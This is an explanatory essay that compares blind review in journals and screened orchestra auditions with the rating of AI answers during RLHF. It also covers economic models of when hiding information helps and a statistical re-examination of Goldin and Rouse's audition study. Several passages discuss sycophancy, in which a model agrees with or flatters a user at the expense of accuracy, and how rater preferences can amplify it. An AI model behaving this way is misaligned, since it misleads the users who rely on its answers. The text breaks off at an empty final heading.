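# Blind evaluation in peer review and orchestra auditions, and its lessons for rating AI answers

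## What blinding hides, and how AI answers are rated

Blind evaluation means withholding from judges a fact that could bias them. An orchestra's jury listens to a violinist it cannot see, or a referee reads a manuscript with no names on it. The hidden fact, or cue, may be a person's sex, name or university, and the hope is that judges who lack it will attend to the work. Orchestras and scientific journals have used the method for decades. Companies that train AI systems also rely on judges, who compare answers that a model has written. The cue that biases these judges may be the user's stated opinion, since they may favour whichever answer agrees with it.

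### Peer review and the screened audition

In peer review, an editor asks other specialists to assess research before deciding whether to publish it. Under single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Ballantyne and Celniker note in *No Peeking* (2024), an essay defending blind review, that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, one of the most prominent American journals, uses single-blind review.

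Double-blind review hides the authors from the reviewers as well. The deciding editor still sees everyone's name under the definitions in NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard. A few journals hide the authors even from the editor. The philosophy journal *Ergo*, for example, warns people it invites to review a paper that they might be its author. Double-blind review also works at scale. ICLR, a machine-learning conference that uses it, decided on 13,763 papers for its 2026 meeting, using 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers.

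American orchestras adopted screened auditions mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Before then, music directors largely handpicked their players, often from the male students of a small group of teachers. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, describe the newer procedure. A heavy cloth that lets sound through, or something like a large room divider, separates the player from the jury. Each candidate has a number, and only the orchestra's personnel manager knows the matching name. The candidate plays set excerpts for five or ten minutes, and the jury writes its rating next to the number. Some orchestras roll out a carpet so that footsteps do not reveal the player's sex. Where there is no carpet, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the sound of footsteps himself. These precautions guard against leakage, in which a judge works out what the screen is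 meant to hide from what can still be seen or heard. Most auditions have three rounds, and the screen is usually removed before the last, which the music director attends.

### Two directions of hiding

"Blind" evaluation can mean hiding the identity of the person being judged from the judge, as an orchestra's screen does, or hiding the judge's identity from that person. Single-blind review does only the second. The reviewer still sees the author's name, so single-blind review can't prevent bias for or against that name, but it lets the reviewer be frank about a paper whose author may one day sit on a hiring committee. Double-blind review hides both identities. Goldin and Rouse remark that a screen can also conceal the jury from the player, though that is not its main purpose.

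A leak in November 2025 showed what can happen when anonymity fails. A bug in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior academics who oversee a paper's reviews). Someone collected and circulated the details of more than ten thousand submissions, 45% of the conference's total. ICLR (2025) found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes, and it saw signs of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. Some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion, restored the reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state, and gave every paper a new area chair.

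A reviewer whom nobody can identify can be careless or spiteful without consequence. Ballantyne and Celniker concede this, and suggest that journals could publish reviewers' names once the review is over. That dispute is about accountability, whereas the kind of blinding that bears on bias hides information from the person judging.

### Which facts a judge can do without

Hiding information from judges at random would make their judgments worse, so Ballantyne and Celniker classify information by the question the judge has to answer. Information is task-relevant if it is good evidence for answering that question accurately, and task-irrelevant otherwise. For a fingerprint analyst who has to say whether two prints match, the suspect's alibi is task-irrelevant, even though it may matter to the jury.

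Whether a piece of information is relevant can depend on the task. In what the essay calls tiered review, a reviewer first assesses a study's methods without seeing its results, then receives the results and assesses the conclusions. The results are irrelevant to the first task, and a reviewer who dislikes them might start finding fault with the methods, but they are essential to the second. NISO has replaced "blinding" with "anonymized" to avoid a term that some consider ableist, but Ballantyne and Celniker keep "blinding" because it also covers hiding information such as a study's results or a user's opinion, which have no identity to anonymise.

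Information can also be task-relevant and still bias a reviewer. Ballantyne and Celniker imagine an old-school reviewer who is annoyed by new statistical methods. This reviewer has to know which methods a paper uses to judge them, but knowing also biases the review. Blinding cannot help, because it would hide information the reviewer needs.

Ballantyne and Celniker draw on this distinction to propose a norm they call presumptive blinding. Under this norm, once the people in a field have decided that some information is task-irrelevant, they should hide it from reviewers unless someone shows that hiding it has a significant downside. Ballantyne and Celniker claim that the norm will lead outsiders to trust the field more and make reviewers more impartial, in the sense of attending only to what is task-relevant. They argue that removing one source of error makes accurate verdicts more likely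 over many reviews, not that an impartial reviewer is always right.

Ballantyne and Celniker consider an objection to blinding. If 95% of an author's past papers were good, and a reviewer's own ability to tell good papers from bad is less reliable than that, the reviewer would do better to trust the name. They reply that real reviewers can never know when a track record deserves such trust, because published work leaves out the failures, teams and topics change, and some researchers lower their standards after promotion. They conclude that a track record is best treated as task-irrelevant. That seems too quick. Their reasons show that a reputation is a noisy signal which reviewers will find hard to weigh, but it can still carry information. Their better argument is empirical. They cite a study of submissions to a conference on decision-making, in which reviewers who knew the authors' names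 showed biases and predicted quality no better than reviewers who did not.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A chatbot starts out as a model that continues text, and its developers then train it further to answer people well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. It is much easier to say which of two answers is better, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as one of the main intuitions behind the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model, sets out the steps.

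The model receives a prompt, the message it has to answer, and writes two or more answers. A rater, which may be a person or another model, reads the prompt and the answers and picks the best one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work and, to save time, had them rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise choices, and ranking nine yields 36.

Human choices are too slow and expensive to guide the whole of training, so the developers next fit a reward model to them. This is a second model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. What connects scores to choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between them:

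P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The formula therefore predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction. To fit the reward model, the developers start with the raters' choices and adjust the model so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Each time a rater picks B, the adjustment pushes B's score up and A's down.

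The formula treats disagreement among raters as noise around a real difference in strength between the answers. But a preference that raters share directly affects the scores. If 73 raters in 100 prefer an answer because it flatters the user, the fitted gap will be about 1, just as it would be if they preferred it for its accuracy. No one can tell the two cases apart from the score alone, because it combines everything that raters care about. Lambert's companion *Lecture 8* names helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that this one number compresses.

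In the last step, the developers train the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the ideal result of this process, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βs) and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Here s is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, a β of 2 makes the odds about 7.4 to 1, so the policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Raters' biases matter so much because training can strengthen them. The bias discussed here is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with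 or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

Developers have since extended this recipe by repeating the steps over many rounds. In mathematics, where a program can check the result, they can do without a rater's opinion. Models now do part of the rating as well, though Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems is unknown. An AI judge works from written instructions. For example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) gives GPT-4 instructions to be impartial and disregard the length of the answers, followed by the user's question and both answers.

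How much developers can hide from a rater depends heavily on who wrote the prompt. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors who rated the answers had to infer what the customer wanted. Developers could, in principle, hide part of the customer's message from such a rater. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead had each crowdworker write a message, choose between two answers and continue the conversation from the chosen one. The rater was therefore also the user, and could not be blinded to their own opinion. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether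 the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Splitting the two roles makes long conversations hard to collect, because the writer has to wait for someone else's choice before continuing.

### The Great Wall example

Suppose a user asks an AI model, "I'm fairly sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it?" The wall "certainly isn't visible from the Moon", according to NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005). Alan Bean, who walked on the Moon with Apollo 12, recalled seeing nothing man-made on Earth from there. The model produces answer A, which agrees with the user, and answer B, which corrects them.

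| | What an unblinded rater sees | What a rater blinded to the opinion sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | I'm fairly sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is it? | Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? |
| Answer A | Yes, you're right. The wall is long enough to see from the Moon. | Yes. The wall is long enough to see from the Moon. |
| Answer B | No. The wall is far too narrow to see from the Moon. | No. The wall is far too narrow to see from the Moon. |

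Blinding takes some work even in this small example. Deleting the user's first sentence would leave only "Is it?", so someone has to rewrite the question. They also have to remove "you're right" from answer A, or the answer will reveal the user's opinion, much as footsteps can reveal who is behind an audition screen.

Whether the user's opinion is task-irrelevant depends on what the rater has to decide. It is no evidence about what an astronaut can see, so it doesn't help a rater judge which answer is true, but it may well count in judging which answer would help this user more. A good reply to someone who is fairly sure might explain where the mistake comes from, and a rater unaware of the user's belief may see no point in the explanation. The opinion could then be both relevant and biasing, as the new statistics were for the old-school reviewer.

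Advocates of blinding say hiding a name improves the judgement of a paper or a performance. Hiding the user's opinion may improve the rating of an answer in the same way, so that raters choose B more often, but it may also remove information they need to judge well.

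## Economic models of when hiding information helps

Hiding a cue makes judges more accurate if they would have used it badly, but less accurate if they would have used it well. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in the context of employers and job applicants. Their models also consider that people may work more or less hard depending on what the judge can see, which a simple case for blinding leaves out.

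### Three sources of discrimination

In economics, discrimination means treating otherwise identical people from different groups differently. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) distinguish three sources in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and so marks its members down. In accurate statistical discrimination, the employer cannot observe how productive an applicant is, but knows that one group is less productive on average and treats membership in it as evidence of lower productivity. Inaccurate statistical discrimination follows the same reasoning from a false belief, which may be a stereotype or result from a lack of information. For example, an employer could be right about the average productivity of two populations but not know that only the strongest members of one apply.

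If judges can't infer what is hidden, blinding stops all three kinds of discrimination, but its effect on accuracy differs. It improves the judgements of a judge acting on taste, who loses no useful information, and worsens those of a judge with accurate beliefs, who loses real evidence. If the beliefs are inaccurate, the result depends on how wrong they are, since a slightly exaggerated belief can still be better than none.

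It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which kind of discrimination is occurring. When employers treat two equally productive groups differently, they may be prejudiced, or they may only be mistaken about the groups' productivity, and a researcher can easily confuse the two. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination from ten journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that fewer than 7% allowed for false beliefs in their analysis. The distinction matters because accurate information can correct false beliefs without any blinding.

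Some evidence suggests that evaluators handle group information badly. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) told evaluators how groups had performed and let them gather more information about the individual candidate before deciding. On average, evaluators gathered too little, and irrelevant comparisons between groups influenced both their first and final assessments. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of peer review, concluded that reviewers' preferences for certain kinds of author were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

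The same distinctions apply to a rater who sees a user's opinion. In the Great Wall example, a rater might favour answer A because they like agreement, which resembles taste. Or they might reason that people who feel fairly sure are usually right. This is a statistical inference, which may or may not be sound.

### A worked example

A small model shows how large a bias has to be before blinding improves accuracy. It follows the approach of Aigner and Cain's 1977 paper, which *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) calls the canonical model of statistical discrimination. A judge estimates the quality of work from two groups of equal size. Quality has variance 1 within each group, and the group means are 0.2 above and 0.2 below the overall average. The judge sees a signal equal to the true quality plus random noise with variance 1. The measure of accuracy is mean squared error,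 the average squared difference between the judge's estimate and the true quality, so lower is better.

The first judge sees the group and has accurate beliefs about it. Quality and noise have equal variance, so the judge's best estimate is halfway between the group's mean and the signal. If the signal is 1, the estimate is 0.6 for someone from the stronger group and 0.4 for someone from the weaker group. The mean squared error is (1 × 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.5.

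A blind judge can combine the signal only with the overall average. Across both groups together, quality has a variance of 1 + 0.2², or 1.04. The best weight to put on the signal is 1.04 / 2.04, about 0.51, so everyone with a signal of 1 gets 0.51. The mean squared error is (1.04 × 1) / 2.04, which is also about 0.51. Blinding therefore raises the error by about 0.01, or 2% of the informed judge's error. The informed judge gets this small advantage by giving different marks to identical performances, which many people would consider unfair even if it improves accuracy.

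Suppose the informed judge is biased, adding b to every mark in one group and subtracting b from every mark in the other. This raises the mean squared error by b². Blinding gives a lower error once b² exceeds 0.0098, which happens when b is larger than about 0.1, or a tenth of the standard deviation of quality within a group. This threshold is about the size of the systematic error that blinding itself introduces. A blind judge pulls everyone towards the overall average, which underrates the stronger group by about 0.1 and overrates the weaker group by the same amount.

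The numbers change when the evidence of quality is noisier. A hurried review or a five-minute audition may be a poor guide to quality, so suppose the noise has a variance of 4.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of an accurate judge who sees the group | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Error of a blind judge | 0.510 | 0.825 |
| Cost of blinding | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Bias above which blinding pays | 0.10 | 0.16 |

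The informed judge now trusts the signal less and puts four-fifths of the weight on the group's mean, up from half. The cue adds more information when the work itself reveals less, so the bias has to be larger before a judge is better off without the cue.

Noisier work makes knowing the group more useful, but it also makes false beliefs about the groups more harmful. If the judge is wrong about the group means, half of the error passes into the estimates when the noise variance is 1, and four-fifths when it is 4. These two effects almost cancel, so at both noise levels blinding helps once the judge believes the gap between the groups is more than about twice its true size, or gets its direction wrong.

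The loss from blinding is small here because the groups barely differ. Doubling the gap between them roughly quadruples the loss, and with no gap there is no loss. The loss therefore depends heavily on which cue is hidden. A musician's sex may carry almost no information about how well she plays, while an author's track record could carry a lot. Even then the loss may be hard to detect. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that blind scores predicted papers' later success as well as non-blind ones did. When the cue is a user's opinion, its value depends on how often confident users are right and whether the rater can check the facts. A rater who can't check them has a noisy signal, and so has the most to learn from the opinion.

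Blinding also does not make the groups' average marks equal. The blind judge in the example still gives the stronger group higher marks on average because its work is better. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* describes an extreme case in which the other facts about an applicant fully account for the difference between the groups. Forbidding the judge to consider group membership then has no effect.

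### When effort depends on the judge

The discussion so far has assumed that the work is finished before it is judged. But authors and musicians decide how much effort to make, and they take the judge's habits into account. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) builds its model around this decision. An agent prepares a project, and an evaluator gets a subjective signal of its quality and accepts or rejects it. Beforehand, the evaluator chooses between informed review, in which she can see the agent's ability, and blind review, in which she can't. She cannot commit in advance to a standard for acceptance.

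An ideal standard would select good projects and make effort worth the agent's while. But by the time the evaluator sees a project, the effort is over, so she has reason to care only about selection. Ability is evidence of quality, so she accepts a highly able agent's project on a middling signal and demands an excellent one from a less able agent. Taylor and Yildirim show that, compared with the ideal, informed review is too lenient on high-ability agents and too harsh on low-ability ones. As a result, strong agents can get by with less effort, and weak agents may decide not to try.

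She might promise to be more even-handed, but nobody would have reason to believe her, since she would want to break the promise whenever a project came in. Blind review solves this problem because she cannot adjust her standard to an ability she doesn't see. Everyone then faces the same standard, which often gives better incentives. The drawback, as in the worked example, is that she lacks information that would have helped her select.

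The evaluator prefers blind review when most agents have high ability, acceptance is worth a lot to them, or the signal of quality is precise. The opposite of each condition favors informed review. In *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (2019), the economist Jasmin Droege explains that when most agents have high ability, keeping everyone working matters more than assessing each project, but when most have low ability, it is crucial to pick out the good projects. The effect of precision matches the worked example, where noise made the cue more valuable.

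Taylor and Yildirim apply their model to academic refereeing, where its conditions can favour opposite policies for the same journal. A leading journal attracts strong authors whose careers depend on acceptance, which favours blind review. If its referees are also poor at telling good papers from bad, that favours informed review. The model alone does not determine which consideration matters more.

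Models also disagree about how the precision of an evaluation affects the value of hiding information. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) studies the campaign to stop employers asking applicants about criminal records. In its model, people with a record are less likely to have had the opportunity to acquire a skill. Workers who have the opportunity decide whether to take it, and the employer sees the result of an imperfect test of whether they did. Hiding the record can help both sides, hurt both, or help either one while hurting the other. The employer gains only when showing the record would have discouraged some workers from acquiring the skill. Hiding the record always hurts an employer who can measure skill very precisely. This is close to the opposite of what Taylor and Yildirim found. Hiding the record can also hurt the workers it is supposed to protect. When too few people in the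 whole population could have acquired the skill, an employer who can't tell the groups apart may stop hiring from either.

*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models an evaluator who is wrong about each group's average ability and learns from results how much effort achieves. Hiding group membership merges these errors into one average error but doesn't remove it. An evaluator who overestimates ability on average will see worse results than expected, and may wrongly conclude that effort achieves little. Group-blind assessment can then settle into any of several stable outcomes, some of them badly distorted.

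### An audition with a prejudiced evaluator

Unlike the evaluator in Taylor and Yildirim's model, the one in Droege's is prejudiced, and everyone knows it. He values a musician's ability at 1 or 2, and the quality of the performance at 1 or 2. He adds the two and, if the musician is a woman, subtracts β, a number between 0 and 2 that measures his bias. He hires the musician if the total exceeds the random value of a substitute. In an informed audition he sees a CV that gives the musician's ability and sex, and in a blind audition he sees neither. Musicians choose between high and low effort, and high effort is harder for the less able ones.

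Under Droege's formulas, when β is 1.6, an able woman in an informed audition has a 56% chance of getting the job if she works hard and a 28% chance if she doesn't. An able man has a 100% chance if he works hard and 72% if he doesn't. Neither works hard, because the extra 28 percentage points are worth less to them than the extra effort. Her prospects are poor anyway, and his are good anyway. Less able men also apply and make little effort.

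When players audition behind a screen, those of either sex have a 78% chance of success after a fine performance and a 22% chance after a weak one. The reward for working hard has doubled, partly because the evaluator now also treats a fine performance as evidence of ability. Able players of both sexes work hard, and less able players don't audition because neither level of effort is worthwhile for them.

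The evaluator himself prefers the blind audition whenever his bias, β, exceeds 1.2, however many able players there are. Between about 1.12 and 1.2, he prefers it only if able players are scarce enough. When his bias is low, he prefers to see CVs, which let him attract only able players, while a screen would also draw weaker ones hoping to pass for better. A threshold of 1.2 is high, because at that level the evaluator minds hiring a woman more than he minds hiring a player of low ability in place of one of high ability. But Droege counts the evaluator's distaste as part of his own payoff, so above the threshold even a prejudiced man gains from choosing not to see who is playing.

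Able women prefer to play behind the screen when the bias is high. When it is low, they would rather show their CVs, and less able women benefit from hiding theirs.

Droege offers the model to explain Goldin and Rouse's finding that screens improved women's chances, and argues that it points to taste-based rather than statistical discrimination. The model fits the finding, but a jury that wrongly believed women were weaker players would also hire more of them once it couldn't see them. A rise in the number of women hired therefore can't show whether the jury had acted on taste or on a false belief, two causes that Bohren and colleagues warn against confusing.

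The screen's advantages shrink when Droege allows for luck, so that a player who makes little effort sometimes performs well. If the chance of this exceeds roughly 4%, less able players no longer stay away from a blind audition. At 10%, a highly biased evaluator can be sure of doing better with a screen only if more than about 46% of the pool is able. For some combinations of bias and ability, neither kind of audition is worth holding, which Droege calls market failure. Her remedy is to improve the pool, for example by finding and training talented children early.

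### When the score is already biased

All of these models assume that the judge's evidence, however noisy, is fair to both groups. Suppose instead that two groups are equally good, but a test adds 0.2 to one group's scores and subtracts 0.2 from the other's. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, a judge who knows about this bias and can see each person's group corrects for it and has a mean squared error of 0.50. A blind judge can't make the correction and has an error of 0.51. Blinding reduces accuracy by the same amount as in the first example, but the moral position is different. Whereas the informed judge in that example treated identical performances differently, this judge needs to know the group in order to treat equally good people alike, so blinding keeps the test's unfairness in place.

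*When 'blind' selection works* (Rabinovitch, 2026) argues against routine concealment mainly because correcting a biased selection tool requires the information that blinding hides. People seem reluctant to use that information even when they know they need it to correct the bias. *Bias Is Not Color Blind* (Rabinovitch, Vu and Shalvi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,621 subjects. Hiring professionals and laypeople were asked to choose the best candidate for a job, and could reveal a factor that biased the selection test. More than half left the factor hidden when it was gender or race, but only 30% did when it was situational, such as the time of day the candidate took the test.

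Confusion does not explain the difference, since the researchers told participants that gender or race had unfairly affected the scores and explained how to correct for it, according to the Amsterdam School of Economics. Those who left the information hidden worried more about how they looked to others and to themselves. They had some reason to worry, because job seekers in the study regarded a manager who looked up a candidate's gender as more biased than one who looked up a situational factor.

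The experiments are good evidence that people will give up accuracy to look impartial. They are weaker evidence that real employers should reveal more, because the participants had reliable information about how the test was biased and how to correct for it, which employers seldom have. A judge who only suspects a bias may overcorrect, or use the correction to hide a preference. One way to avoid this is to have someone else, who knows the cue, adjust the scores by a fixed rule and show the judge only the adjusted scores.

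### Hiding the judge from the judged

Incentives also matter when the person being evaluated doesn't know who the evaluator is. An employee who knows which manager will decide on her promotion has reason to please that manager, even if that means neglecting work the organisation needs. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that tested this with 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces. They were recent graduates on two-year contracts, most of them eager for a permanent post. Each had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one to be the evaluator whose opinion would count. They told two-thirds of the civil servants who it was at the start of the cycle, while the remaining third learned only at the end. The researchers did not tell the supervisors in either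 group.

When the civil servants knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other did. The evaluator was chosen at random, so the most likely reason is that they had tried to win his favor. When they didn't know, the two supervisors' ratings did not differ significantly. They sought favor partly through real work. Civil servants who knew their evaluator reported doing more of the tasks he assigned and improving more in the areas he cared about. The evidence for flattery is indirect. Those who didn't know were somewhat less likely to name their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job.

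The uncertainty improved their work. Colleagues, whose views had no bearing on promotion, rated the uninformed civil servants 0.22 points higher, about the same as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The uninformed group also earned 2.3% more, reflecting bonuses tied to things like attendance and overtime. For nurses, the difference was equivalent to almost six extra night shifts a month. About a quarter of the sample dropped out before the final survey, mainly because they changed jobs, but the dropout rates were similar in both groups, and the main results held when the researchers corrected for the dropouts.

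De Janvry and colleagues found that evaluators gave higher ratings to civil servants from their own home town, but only when the civil servant knew who the evaluator was. The evaluators knew whom they were rating in both cases, so the researchers infer that the favouritism came mostly from the civil servants, who found it easier to win over someone from home. Hiding the civil servants' home towns from evaluators might have left most of the problem in place.

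The method worked because the two supervisors valued some of the same work but had to be flattered separately. If the same flattery had pleased both, uncertainty about which one would decide would not have discouraged it. AI training may be closer to the second case. Raters already vary unpredictably from answer to answer, but if most of them like agreement, an answer that agrees will score well with almost any of them.

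## Orchestra auditions: the archival study and the dispute over it

In the economists' models, the value of a screen depends on how biased the jury is and how much it would learn by seeing the musicians, and theory can't supply either number. The best-known attempt to measure what a screen does in practice is Goldin and Rouse's study of American orchestras, which many people regard as proof that screens got women hired. In 2019 several critics argued that the study doesn't prove this. Their case was good against its most quoted numbers but weaker against the idea that screens helped women at all.

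### Auditions and their records

In the preliminary round of an audition, the committee eliminates unqualified players and may advance as many or as few as it likes. It has the same freedom in the semifinal, a round many orchestras did not hold until the 1980s. A woman can therefore advance from either round without taking another player's place, whereas the final usually has only one winner.

Goldin and Rouse found that committees used a screen in 84% of the preliminaries and 78% of the semifinals in the records they studied, but in only 17% of the finals. Committees therefore identified candidates by number and used carpet to muffle their footsteps mostly in the early rounds.

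Little information about the candidates seems to have leaked through the screen. Everyone plays the same short excerpts, which leave little room for a recognisable style. The musicians and personnel managers Goldin and Rouse spoke to said that juries could identify at most a few candidates, and that jurors who tried to guess were usually wrong. This is only testimony, and it concerns who was playing, so a juror who could not name the player might still have had a hunch about the player's sex.

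The study draws on two sets of records. The first is personnel managers' lists of who came to each audition and who advanced, which Goldin and Rouse gathered from eight major orchestras for the late 1950s to 1995. Much of this material lay in basement files, according to a column by Faye Flam in The Japan Times (2019). The final sample has 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds, with 14,121 person-rounds (one musician's appearance in one round). The second set is the lists of players in concert programmes, which yielded 1,128 new members of 11 orchestras between 1970 and 1996. Goldin and Rouse worked out most candidates' sex from their first names and consulted three baby-name books for the harder cases.

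Women's share of these orchestras rose steeply over the period. Until about 1980, none of the five most prestigious had more than 12% women. Before 1970, women made up less than 10% of new players, but from the early 1980s they made up about 35% in Boston and Chicago and about half in New York. Over the same decades, orchestras began to advertise their vacancies widely, committees of players took over much of the choosing from conductors, and women's share of candidates rose from 33% in the 1970s to 39% in the 1990s. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the screen.

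### The same musician with and without a screen

In the simplest comparison, women's success rate was 2.2 percentage points below men's in auditions that were blind from start to finish, and 0.6 points above men's in all other auditions. Women also did worse relative to men in blind auditions when each round is compared separately.

Goldin and Rouse's explanation is that the women who came to blind auditions were weaker players on average. If so, the simple comparison mixes the effect of the screen with a difference in the players' ability. But the records contain names, so they could follow individual musicians across auditions, and about a quarter of the musicians had entered more than one.

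This allowed them to use individual fixed effects. The statistical model gives each musician a baseline, which stands for whatever ability stays constant, and estimates how far the results depart from it when there is a screen. Suppose a violinist advances in one of four open rounds, where the jury can see her, and in two of four blind ones. Her results count in favour of the screen, whatever her ability. A violinist heard only in open rounds adds nothing to the estimate, because she has no blind result to compare. The model estimates the same change for men and subtracts it from the women's, because a committee may let more people through in some rounds than in others.

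The figures for musicians who auditioned both blind and non-blind can be read without a statistical model. Each cell gives the share who succeeded and the number of person-rounds.

| | Women, blind | Women, open | Men, blind | Men, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
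| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |
| Whole audition | 2.7% of 445 | 1.7% of 599 | 2.6% of 816 | 2.7% of 1,102 |

In the preliminaries, women did 9.3 points better behind the screen and men did 2.3 points worse, a relative gain for women of 11.6 points. The relative gain was 28.1 points in the finals, but in the semifinals the screen hurt women badly.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. In the finals, they represent four wins in 17 blind performances (23.5%) and two in 23 open ones (8.7%). If those six wins had fallen at random among the 40 performances, four or more would have been in the blind rounds about one time in five. The preliminary figures are based on larger numbers, but Goldin and Rouse mention in a note that the open preliminaries all come from one orchestra. Part of the screen's apparent effect could therefore be a difference between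 that orchestra and the rest.

### The estimates

Goldin and Rouse then controlled for the year, the size of the round, the musician's earlier auditions and several other factors. The table gives their results in percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and researchers conventionally call an estimate statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error.

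| | Average success rate | Effect of the screen on women, relative to men | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 18.4% | +11.1 | 6.7 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 18.5% | −2.5 | 25.1 |
| Semifinal | 34.9% | −23.5 | 13.3 |
| Final | 20.0% | +33.1 | 18.1 |
| Winning the job | under 3% | +1.1 | 1.3 |

The estimate in the last row leaves out the controls. Including them lowers it to 0.6. The standard error for preliminaries followed by a semifinal is very large because only three of those rounds were open.

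No estimate in the table is twice its standard error, yet Goldin and Rouse describe the gains in the preliminaries and the finals as statistically significant. They are probably relying on the p-values given with these estimates, 0.063 and 0.042. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if there were really no effect. These two come from tests of whether a woman does better with a screen than without one, not whether she gains more than a man does, which Goldin and Rouse identify as the quantity of interest. In the finals, for example, the estimates imply that a woman gains 27 points and a man loses 6. The p-value of 0.042 is for the woman's 27-point gain. The p-value for the 33-point difference between them would be about 0.07, and the one for the relative gain in the preliminaries would be about 0.10.

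Only women's gain relative to men's bears on discrimination. If committees advanced more people of both sexes in blind rounds, women would do better behind a screen even if no jury had ever been biased against them.

A stricter comparison, possible for three of the orchestras, uses only musicians who auditioned for the same orchestra before and after it changed its policy. This removes the concern that orchestras with screens were friendlier to women all along. The relative gain for women is 4.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9. But in the same calculation, men were about 40 percentage points more likely to advance behind the screen. The screen alone is unlikely to explain an increase that large, so the blind and open rounds in this sample presumably differed in other ways too.

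The roster data also give a positive estimate with a wide margin of error. Goldin and Rouse examined whether a woman filled each vacancy. After allowing for differences between orchestras and a separate trend in each, they estimate that blind auditions raised the chance by 7.5 percentage points, from an average of about 30%. The underlying coefficient is only 1.3 times its standard error.

### Where the famous numbers come from

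The study is famous for Goldin and Rouse's conclusion that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from "certain preliminary rounds" by 50 percent and her chance of winning the final "severalfold". It is also known for their statement that the screen may explain 25 percent of the increase in the share of women in the orchestras.

"Orchestrating Impartiality" does not show how the 50 percent was calculated, but the figure fits the preliminaries of musicians heard both with and without a screen, where women's success rate was 19.3% without the screen and 28.6% with it, a rise of 48%. "Severalfold" fits the same musicians' finals, where the rate rose from 8.7% to 23.5%, a factor of 2.7 based on two wins without a screen and four with one. If "severalfold" instead comes from the model's estimate of 33 percentage points, the factor is larger, but the estimate is based on the same musicians.

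The 25 percent figure comes from a short calculation based on the rosters. Suppose an orchestra of 100 players, 10 of them women, replaces two players a year for 25 years. If women fill 10% of the vacancies, the orchestra will still have 10 women at the end. If the screen raises their share by 7.5 percentage points, to 17.5%, it will have 13.75. The additional 3.75 women are a quarter of the actual increase, which was about 15. The paper also contains a different 25 percent, which is the 7.5 points as a proportion of the 30% average. Both figures are uncertain because they depend on the 7.5-point estimate, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

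Goldin and Rouse were more cautious in the published version of their paper than in the 1997 working paper. The working paper's abstract gives the 50 percent and "severalfold" figures without caveats, and attributes between 25% and 46% of the rise in women's share of the orchestras to blind auditions. The published abstract omits all these figures and says that some estimates have large standard errors and that one persistent effect goes in the opposite direction.

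Few people who repeated the numbers included the warnings. Hot Air (2019), a conservative American site, quotes a 2013 Guardian article saying that a screen in the preliminary round makes a woman 50% more likely to reach the finals. Goldin and Rouse made that claim only for preliminary rounds not followed by a semifinal. Hot Air's own account is less accurate still, claiming that orchestras with blind auditions are 50% more likely to hire women. The study's estimate for hiring is an increase of one percentage point, with a margin of error larger than the estimate.

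### The critics of 2019

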